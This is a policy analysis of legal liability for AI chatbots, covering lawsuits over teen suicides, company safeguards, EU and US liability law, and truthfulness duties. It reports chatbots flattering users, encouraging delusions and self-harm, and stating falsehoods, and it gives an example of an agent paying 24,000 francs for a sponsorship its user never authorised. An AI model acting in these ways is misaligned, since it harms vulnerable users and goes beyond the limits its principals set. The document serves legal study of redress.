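Timing alone can't separate these causes, because a lawsuit also attracts publicity and regulators' attention. Other useful evidence includes what the company said, when it began the work, and whether companies that hadn't been sued did the same thing.

Companies rarely credit a lawsuit for a safety improvement, and they have a legal reason not to. American courts generally don't let claimants use a later improvement to prove that a company was careless, since that would discourage companies from making improvements. But California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of this rule doesn't apply to strict product liability. The court reasoned that a mass manufacturer would make the improvement anyway to avoid further lawsuits. The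 families suing OpenAI in San Francisco may therefore be able to show a jury the company's newer safeguards as evidence that a safer ChatGPT was possible.

### Character.AI and its teenage users

Garcia's lawsuit probably explains the timing of the first safety features. ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself* reports that Character.AI announced them in a blog post on the day she sued. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* quotes a message in which the company mourned "one of our users" and pointed readers to the new features. Such features take more than a day to build, so the company had either planned them already or expected the lawsuit.

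The model for teenagers followed in December, days after A.F. and another mother sued. But Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reports that the company said it had spent the past month developing the model, so the second suit can't explain why the work began, although the first might.

The biggest change came a year later, when Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then, the company limited them to two hours of chat a day, and lowered the limit as the date approached. It also introduced a new age-checking system.

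Character.AI attributed the decision to news reports and to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. At the time, the Federal Trade Commission was questioning seven companies about how their chatbots affected children. The day before, two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors, and California had just passed a law requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI and advise minors to take breaks (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

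The announcement cited no internal safety research, according to Futurism, and in August the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, had told Wired that his six-year-old daughter loved the app. The company seems to have acted more because of outside pressure than because it had discovered a danger. Lawsuits were surely part of that pressure, since Judge Conway had ruled in May that Garcia could sue over the lack of age checks, and any teenager who kept chatting might become another claimant.

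The ban also meant giving up only a fairly small share of Character.AI's users. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reports that the service had about 20 million monthly users, of whom fewer than 10% said they were under 18. That is fewer than 2 million declared minors, though some children no doubt lie about their age.

The Dispatch's *AI Chatbots and Product Liability, Explained* (2025) had predicted in June that strict liability might lead companies to check ages, moderate more aggressively and disclose risks more clearly, or else withdraw their apps. Character.AI took some of these precautions and withdrew its main feature, but only from minors. The ban does not protect adults who believe a character that claims to be a licensed therapist. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, objected that the company had kept the design features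 that make users, including adults, emotionally dependent. Garcia called the age checks "meaningless" unless the company explained how they would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*.

Meta made a similar but milder change at about the same time, though these families had not sued it. Reuters had reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples were inaccurate and removed them, and announced that parents would be able to block its AI characters. Bad publicity and regulators can evidently push a company to add this kind of safeguard without a lawsuit over a death.

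### OpenAI after the Raine lawsuit

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) confirms that OpenAI published its post about ChatGPT's safeguards on the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company. The post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), does not mention the parents. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so immediately. The cases therefore at least brought the announcement forward.

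OpenAI did some of the work before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit can't have caused it. The company released GPT-5 in August, before the lawsuit was filed later that month, and the post states that undesirable responses in mental health emergencies were more than 25% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o.

The lawsuit probably had more effect on speed. On 26 August, OpenAI promised parental controls "soon". A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* promised them "within the next month", and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* confirms that they arrived in September. The August post also suggested letting adults choose somebody for ChatGPT to contact in a crisis, but that feature didn't launch until 7 May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Privacy may explain some of the delay, since human reviewers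 help decide when to send an alert, but the early political attention was also mostly on children.

OpenAI's age prediction system shows how hard it is to attribute a product change to a single cause. In September 2025, on the day Adam's father and A.F. testified to a Senate subcommittee, OpenAI announced that it would estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT. Between the announcement and the system's release in January 2026, Sam Altman said that better age checks would let the company relax ChatGPT's restrictions for adults, so the system also had a commercial purpose.

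The update about distress came closest to addressing truthfulness. In the August post, OpenAI gave the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and believes he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might have played along, but OpenAI wanted it to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous, which means contradicting a false belief that the user enjoys. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. This is an improvement for people with delusions, but it doesn't help someone who calmly asks about a cold remedy and gets a wrong answer.

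The retirement of GPT-4o, the model behind many of the lawsuits, looks like the best candidate for a change that litigation forced, though the dates don't fit very well. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers within days because users protested. It kept GPT-4o available for almost six months after the Raines sued. OpenAI retired the model on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That reason is believable because keeping an old model running costs money. The lawsuits may have made the decision easier, but for half a year they did not outweigh the wishes of customers who liked the model's flattery.

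### When the problem is a falsehood

At the end of October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive because Gemma, a family of Google models that developers can download, had falsely stated that she had been accused of rape. Within days, Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try it. The company explained that Gemma was meant for developers and that other people had been asking it factual questions.

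Litigation may have contributed to the withdrawal, since Robby Starbuck had sued Google over similar falsehoods earlier that month and Blackburn had raised his case at a Senate hearing. But Starbuck had been complaining since 2023, and Wolf River Electric had tried Google's correction tools without success. Blackburn's letter probably worked so much faster because a senator can call hearings and write laws. The withdrawal did not correct the model. Developers could still use it, and anyone who had downloaded a copy still had it.

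Companies have meanwhile moved further into subjects where falsehoods are dangerous. In January 2026, with the Raines' suit and several others pending, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records, and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Advisors in September, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). Anthropic emphasises that a person must still review and approve investment recommendations. This review may catch errors, and it also makes it easier to hold the adviser responsible for those that remain.

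These launches are only weak evidence against the prediction, because users still can't reliably obtain compensation and the best-known medical suits, such as Scott Winters's, were filed after ChatGPT Health launched.

### What companies tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to describe the main risks to its business. Anthropic did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. According to Almazora, the company warned of claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn and breach of consumer protection law over harm from its models' outputs, from AI agents that act on their own, or from the way customers use the technology. It added that the law has not settled whether AI systems are products or services, and that the answer could affect how much it has to pay. Judges have mostly avoided that question since Garcia's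 case.

Press accounts of the filing give less attention to persuasion and falsehood than to more dramatic dangers. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counts risk factors on 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, and mentions dangerous misinformation among many other risks. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), based on an earlier version of the prospectus, focuses on agents that run for days inside customers' systems.

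The length doesn't mean much, because shareholders can sue if a company leaves out a risk and its share price later falls, so lawyers tend to list everything. The filing shows that Anthropic takes liability seriously enough to disclose it, but warning investors doesn't make Claude any more accurate. The delay that Almazora describes had a different cause. Anthropic postponed training its next base model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft.

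Anthropic has promised to reimburse others with no upper limit on the amount, and its insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Anthropic also warned that a catastrophe might be too large for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," to cover. The copyright settlement shows that a lawsuit can cost an AI developer a great deal of money, but it concerned books Anthropic had copied, not anything Claude told a user. Copyright claims are also easier to combine in a class action than claims over chatbot conversations.

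### Insurers write AI out of their policies

Many businesses that use chatbots may already have insurance for the harm they cause, because ordinary liability policies don't mention AI and therefore don't exclude it. Insurers are now preparing to change this. Insurance Journal (2026) reports growing interest in three standard exclusions from ISO, an organisation that drafts policy wording for American insurers, and describes a broader one from the insurer Berkley:

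| Exclusion | What it removes | In the pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, arising from generative AI | The shopper's stroke and the rival brand's defamation claim |
| ISO CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury | The rival's claim, but not the stroke |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products | The stroke, if the shopper sues over a defective product |
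| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Almost any use or development of AI, in policies for directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties | A suit by shareholders who blame the directors for adopting the assistant |

Nobody knows yet how many insurers will use the ISO exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who specialises in insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption, but she thinks some insurers will instead sell AI cover at a higher price. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions, argues that without them an insurer might refuse to cover a business at all.

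An insurer that sells AI cover can charge careful deployers less, whereas a blanket exclusion leaves every pharmacy without cover for AI claims, however careful it is. The exclusion may still make a large chain more careful, because the chain would have to pay for mistakes itself, but it would have less effect on a small pharmacy that couldn't afford a serious claim anyway.

Insurers are also reacting to much more than persuasion. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But almost a quarter of the cases concerned patents and copyright, and about a tenth fell under "personal injury", which in this study covered matters such as privacy and misuse of personal data.

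### Evidence from older industries

Chatbot liability is still too weak to test the prediction properly, so the best evidence comes from industries where companies have paid damages for decades. The two questions to settle are whether liability makes products safer and whether it stops companies from developing useful ones.

Viscusi and Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. Higher costs went with more innovation at low and moderate levels, but reduced innovation at very high levels. For the average company in the sample, liability raised research and development spending, relative to sales, by about 15%. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. However, more research spending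 does not necessarily make products safer, and nobody knows at what level of liability an AI developer would start to cut back on research.

In a 2022 study of medical implants, Galasso and Luo examined a case in which liability did go too far. In the late 1980s, jaw implants coated with Teflon began to break apart inside patients. The manufacturer, Vitek, went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. DuPont won nearly all of these cases, but it spent tens of millions of dollars defending them, over a material that had earned it a few cents per implant. Large suppliers, including DuPont, then stopped or restricted sales to makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo compared implants with other medical devices and found that new patents for implants fell by about a third, while the suppliers' own patenting hardly changed.

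A model developer could be in DuPont's position. If a small company pays $500 a month for a model and uses it to give drug advice, one lawsuit could cost the developer more than that customer will ever pay, even if the developer wins. The developer might then refuse all health start-ups, including careful ones. However, the study shows only that innovation fell, not that patients were worse off, because patents don't indicate how many of the lost implants would have been dangerous.

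In a separate study, Galasso and Luo found that publicity can improve safety too. After news reports in 2009 that CT scanners had given patients excessive radiation, companies developed more technology to reduce the dose. Similarly, frightening stories about a visible danger to teenagers using chatbots quickly led to new safeguards. Publicity is less likely to prevent wrong answers about drugs, because they rarely make the news.

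Some of the best evidence on whether liability improves safety comes from hospitals. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) examined five states that capped damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases between 2003 and 2005. Preventable patient injuries gradually became more common there than in states without new caps. This supports the idea that expected liability affects care, although a hospital patient is more likely than a chatbot user to know who treated her.

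Polinsky and Shavell were more sceptical about products in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They reviewed research on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine and found little evidence that liability had made any of them safer. They argue that makers of widely sold products already have to satisfy regulators and customers, so lawsuits add legal costs without improving safety much. This is a serious argument against relying on liability to address self-harm and child safety, which regulators and journalists already watch. It is weaker for plausible falsehoods about medicine, because users seldom notice them and no American regulator approves a general-purpose chatbot's answers before release.

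## Which changes in the law would make redress effective?

The law would have to change in several ways before somebody misled by a chatbot could count on compensation. The European Union has gone furthest, with product liability rules that start to apply on 9 December 2026 and make it easier to prove that software was defective. But these rules don't cover purely financial losses or damaged reputations, and courts may decide that they don't cover false answers at all. The main American bill would cover more kinds of loss, but it has made little visible progress since September 2025. A duty to be truthful could address falsehoods that victims never discover, but somebody would have to decide what is true.

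### Europe makes software a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. Under both, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The old law left unclear whether software was a product, but the new one covers it, whether it runs on the user's own device or on a company's servers, and treats a company that provides an AI system as a manufacturer. It also covers products that businesses supply for free, which matters because many people use chatbots without paying. India's consumer protection law, by contrast, excludes free services, according to *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026).

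A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Listing everything that might go wrong doesn't make a defective product safe, so a line under the chat window saying that the chatbot can make mistakes would not be enough. Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, including the way children behave. That would make it harder for OpenAI to defend itself in a European court by arguing that Adam Raine had broken its usage policies.

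The shopper who had a stroke could sue the pharmacy if it offered the assistant under its own name, and the developer if the model itself was defective. Either might have to pay her in full and then try to recover some of the money from the other. If the developer is outside the EU, she may be able to sue its importer or its European representative instead. No contract can limit what these companies owe her, so the $100 caps in chatbot companies' terms would not apply to her claim.

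These rules burden small deployers heavily, since they may be strictly liable for a model they can't inspect. The directive gives small software companies some protection from business customers who want their money back, but none from injured users. It also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. If a company builds a product on a free model that volunteers released, an injured user can sue the company but not the volunteers.

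### A defect or just information?

The European Parliament and Council state in the directive's preamble that information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of media files or e-books. The EU's highest court had already taken a similar view in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

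AI companies will surely cite this case, which resembles the American one about the mushroom guide. The shopper's lawyers can reply that the newspaper only carried the advice, while the assistant produced its answer by running software. According to the preamble, software can cause damage "through its execution", and a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.

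The lawyers' reading seems the better one for an AI assistant that a pharmacy offers for checking drugs, but it is less certain for a general-purpose chatbot. The EU's highest court may not settle the question for years, and until then nobody can be sure whether the directive covers the plausible falsehoods that concerned Burtell and Woodside.

### Help with proof

A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within reasonable limits and with protection for trade secrets. Lawsuits in many European countries have traditionally involved much less disclosure than American ones. In some situations the court must also presume part of her case:

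| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | In the pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not disclose evidence as ordered | A defect | The pharmacy refuses to hand over its test results |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The law required the assistant to keep logs for safety reasons, and it kept none |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | A defect | The assistant recommends 100 tablets instead of one |
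| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The causal link | The shopper's blood pressure rises after she takes a decongestant |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever is too difficult to prove | Nobody can explain why the model gave that answer |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one is the most important for AI, because the claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works, or even why its workings make her case hard to prove. But the directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage, and a probability of one third, as in the earlier example of the 150 people harmed, probably isn't enough. The presumption helps more in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of certainty.

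It may do less for a family like the Raines, who have to show what their son would have done without ChatGPT. A court might count this as a scientific difficulty, since the preamble gives the link between a drug and an illness as an example, but experts could not settle the question by examining the model.

A company can also avoid liability by proving that even the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence should not excuse ordinary invented answers, which developers have known about for years, but it might excuse a new kind of failure. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany will keep it for most products.

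### The losses Europe leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not purely for business use, and the loss of private data. It excludes purely financial loss. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable without fault if the agent injures somebody, but not if it loses the customer's money.

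Jake Moffatt could therefore not have used the directive to recover his air fare, and the Munich publishers could not have used it to protect their reputation. The publishers would also have been excluded because they were companies, and only individuals can claim under the directive. Claimants like these still have to rely on contract law, defamation law and national rules on negligence.

Nor does the directive pay for anybody's lawyer or provide for punitive damages, so many injured users may still not sue.

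### Late laws and a withdrawn proposal

A directive requires governments to pass laws that carry it out, and a claimant normally can't use it directly against a private company. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed their laws, according to Reed Smith. Twelve other countries had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. Claimants in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

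The new rules apply only to products that companies place on the market after 8 December. The old directive continues to cover earlier products, but a substantial software update counts as a new product, so companies that regularly upgrade their chatbots will probably come under the new rules soon.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for people suing under national rules that require fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused a system's output. Depending on national law, it could have helped people recover some losses that the product rules exclude. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

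Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main AI regulation.

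Kokalari's argument is weak on redress, because the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but gives an injured user no right to compensation. Van Sparrentak's example isn't ideal either, since the new product rules already cover exploding chargers and could cover software that injures people. The better reason to revive the proposal is that it could help people who lose money or their reputation.

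### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would define AI systems as products nationwide, so claimants would no longer depend on preliminary rulings like the one in Megan Garcia's case. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. Durbin said it would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

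Under the bill, a claimant could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. She could also claim strict liability if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous. The bill counts training data and unexpected behaviour as part of a system's design. To prove careless design, she would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The strict liability provision omits this requirement but doesn't define a defect, so courts might still impose it.

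The bill's definition of harm is much broader than Europe's. It includes financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. It also includes "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. This comes closer to treating persuasion itself as an injury than any of the torts described so far. A teenager whom a chatbot talked into cutting off his family might have a claim without showing a recognised illness, but someone whose political opinion changed probably would not have one.

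The bill's provision allowing lawsuits mentions only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general. A company such as Wolf River Electric, which lost customers because of Google's false summaries, might therefore be unable to sue under it, even though the bill refers elsewhere to harm to businesses.

The bill would also remove several obstacles that keep claims out of court. Companies could not enforce terms that waive a user's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. That would probably end compulsory arbitration, class-action bans and $100 liability caps for these claims. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, and the period would not run while they were under 18.

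Successful claimants could also recover their lawyers' fees. In the earlier example, a claim for $1 million would take $250,000 of a law firm's time, and the firm would receive a third of any award. The firm would need a 75% chance of winning to break even. If it could also collect the $250,000 from the company, and keep both payments, it would need only a 43% chance:

0.43 × ($333,000 + $250,000) ≈ $250,000.

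The firm would still reject a claim with a 30% chance of success. The bill doesn't make causation easier to prove. Congress also can't remove a First Amendment defence by declaring, as the U.S. Senate bill does, that it sets rules for products "without implicating expressive speech".

The bill's biggest weakness in improving incentives is its treatment of deployers. A deployer would be liable only if it substantially modified the system, deliberately misused it, or had to stand in for a developer that was insolvent or out of the court's reach. If the developer can pay, a pharmacy that used the assistant as the developer intended could be dismissed from the case, even if it never checked any answers. The pharmacy would have little reason under this law to compare answers with drug labels, though it may be able to do so more cheaply than anyone else. The developer would have more reason to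 refuse risky customers.

The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that this could raise concerns about fairness and due process. Covering earlier harm would help existing victims, but it can't change decisions companies have already made.

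The bill may never pass. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists it only as introduced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

### What California has already passed

Two narrower California laws took effect in January 2026. *Acting with AI* explains that one of them, AB 316, stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system acted autonomously. The law would rule out a defense like the suggestion that Air Canada's chatbot was responsible for its own words. But a company can still argue that it was careful, that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that the system did not cause it. Those are usually the arguments that matter, so the law probably changes few outcomes.

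SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. If users might reasonably mistake a chatbot for a person, its operator must tell them it is AI. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees.

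The minimum payment makes small claims much more worthwhile. If a violation cost 5,000 users $50 each, their losses would total only $250,000, but the company could owe $5 million. However, the law requires a chatbot to be truthful about little except being a machine. It also excludes chatbots used only for customer service, so it probably would not apply to the pharmacy's assistant.

Federal law could override such state laws. A budget bill would have banned enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The AI LEAD Act would override state laws only where they conflict with it, and would let states provide stronger protection.

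### A duty to tell the truth

All of these laws depend on somebody suffering harm. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose judging whether the statement is true instead. They argue that tracing the damage from a false statement is difficult and expensive, and misses people who never realise they were deceived. They also prefer not to ask whether a system believes what it states. It is unclear what belief means for an AI system, and a system whose training rewards a falsehood might come to believe it and so pass a test of honesty.

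Their standard, which Burtell and Woodside borrowed, forbids only "negligent falsehoods" that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise, so it would become stricter as the technology improves. An invented court case might have been excusable in 2021, but is much less so now that systems can look cases up. One kind of institution would rule on statements that people challenged, and another would certify whole systems as reliably truthful. Industry or government could run them.

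If a regulator enforced this standard with fines, a company's costs would no longer depend on how many victims sued. Suppose a pharmacy chain's assistant gives two million answers a year. The regulator checks a random 10,000 and finds 20 negligent falsehoods, which implies about 4,000 in the year. At $5,000 each, the fine would be $20 million, even if no customer had noticed a mistake. Checking on this scale seems feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model to check far more claims in their persuasion experiments. But the fine would not compensate injured customers, who would still have to sue.

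In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) similarly propose extending a duty of truth to the companies that provide language models. They found that European law imposes such duties only in particular sectors. They argue that "careless speech", meaning answers that sound helpful and confident but contain subtle errors, misleading references or biased information, gradually damages science, education and shared knowledge, even when no single answer causes much harm.

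### Who would decide what is true

Evans and colleagues worry that a government or political movement could capture the institutions that judge truth and use them for censorship or propaganda. Even honest judges could turn a temporary consensus into an official truth. Evans and colleagues therefore want rules that target only egregious falsehoods, let AI systems propose unconventional theories, and don't tie judges too closely to their past decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell want open, democratic processes to bring models closer to the truth. This would spread the power to judge truth among more people, but a majority could still be wrong.

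Courts already decide what is true in defamation and fraud cases. They are slower than a regulator, but both sides can present evidence, and each ruling concerns one statement. A regulator that tests millions of answers has much more influence over what people read. It would also face a constitutional obstacle in the United States, since the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012).

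The risk of censorship depends on the subject. A regulator can compare an assistant's answer with a drug's official label, an airline's own refund rules or a court's public records without taking sides in a political argument. False answers on these subjects can also easily harm somebody's finances, health or reputation. A duty of truth limited to claims that can be checked against such sources would avoid most of the risk. It could still penalize a company for a correct answer when an official label was out of date, so the company should be able to defend an answer with good evidence. Even then, the duty would do little for families such as the Shamblins, who complain mainly of encouragement rather than falsehood.

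### Treating the chatbot like an employee

Another approach would extend the law of agency, which makes a business responsible for people who act on its behalf. If a human pharmacist carelessly tells a customer that a remedy is safe, the pharmacy is liable even if its managers did nothing wrong. If courts treated an AI assistant the same way, the shopper would only have to show that a pharmacist who gave the same answer would have been careless. She would not have to prove that an engineer was careless.

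This would largely solve the problem of fault, but current law doesn't accept an AI system as an agent. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, try to get the same benefit without giving AI systems legal personality. They point out that Roman law made masters liable for their slaves' business dealings, although slaves had no legal personality either. Under their proposal, courts would consider a system's pursuit of goals in place of intent, its ability to predict in place of foresight, and its safety features in place of care. They would then trace these characteristics to the developers, deployers or users responsible for them.

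Evidence that a company trained its chatbot to win users' approval might help show what objective the chatbot's flattery served. But treating that objective as a stand-in for the company's intent could mislead a court, because a model that tends to please people may encourage a delusion without anyone at the company wanting it to. This evidence therefore seems better suited to proving carelessness than fraud.

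*Acting with AI* proposes choosing the legal rule by who controlled the plan, with the interaction log as the main evidence. If the user directed every step, ordinary product liability would apply. If the user followed the system's plan, as Scott Winters allegedly did when ChatGPT told him to stay in his recliner, courts could borrow from professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation. If the system departed from anything the user had approved, courts could compare it to an employee who abandons his work for his own project, or apply strict product liability.

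In one of its examples, a man asked an AI agent to arrange meetings or a speaking slot at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The log could show that he had authorised the search for meetings but not the payment.

The comparison to a wayward employee could work against victims, because employers traditionally aren't liable for what employees do when they stray from their work. A company could argue that the further its chatbot strayed, the less the company should pay. Strict product liability and laws like AB 316 would have to fill that gap. The approach also depends on complete logs, so the paper's proposed standard of care requires developers to keep them. It would also require systems to check that they are staying within the user's limits, disclose uncertainty and base their actions on reliable information.

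### The victims who never find out

Even a law that made lawsuits much easier might not change a company's decisions if most victims never discovered the chatbot's role. Suppose a new law achieved all the figures in the earlier example of stronger liability except the first, so that still only 20% of victims discovered it. The company would then pay for

0.20 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 9% of the harm.

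That is far below the 26% in that example, and below the 13% at which the $20 million safeguard paid for itself under strict liability.

Companies could help victims find out that they received a false answer, because they often have logs of the conversations. A law could require a company that learns of a dangerous false answer to notify the users who received it, much as carmakers notify the owners of a recalled car. None of the laws and bills described here requires this. Such a duty might discourage companies from looking for errors, so it would work best alongside outside testing.

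The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Fault | Causation | Kind of loss | Speech defences | Cost of suing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | No proof of carelessness | Courts can presume it in some cases | Injury, private property and private data only | A false answer may count as information, not a product | Disclosure helps; no caps on liability |
| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Still required | Courts could have presumed it in some cases | Whatever national law covers | Unchanged | Disclosure for high-risk systems |
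| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Offers strict liability | Unchanged | Adds money, reputation, distress and distorted behaviour | Makes AI a product, but the First Amendment still applies | Lawyers' fees; bans restrictive terms |
| California AB 316 | Removes only the excuse that the AI acted autonomously | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| California SB 243 | Breaking the statute is enough | Still required | At least $1,000 per violation | Unchanged | Lawyers' fees |
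| Truthfulness duty with fines | Asks whether AI systems should have recognised the falsehood | Not needed | No loss needed, but no compensation | Strongest objections, especially in the US | The regulator pays |
| Agency law | The company answers for the chatbot's conduct | Logs help | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
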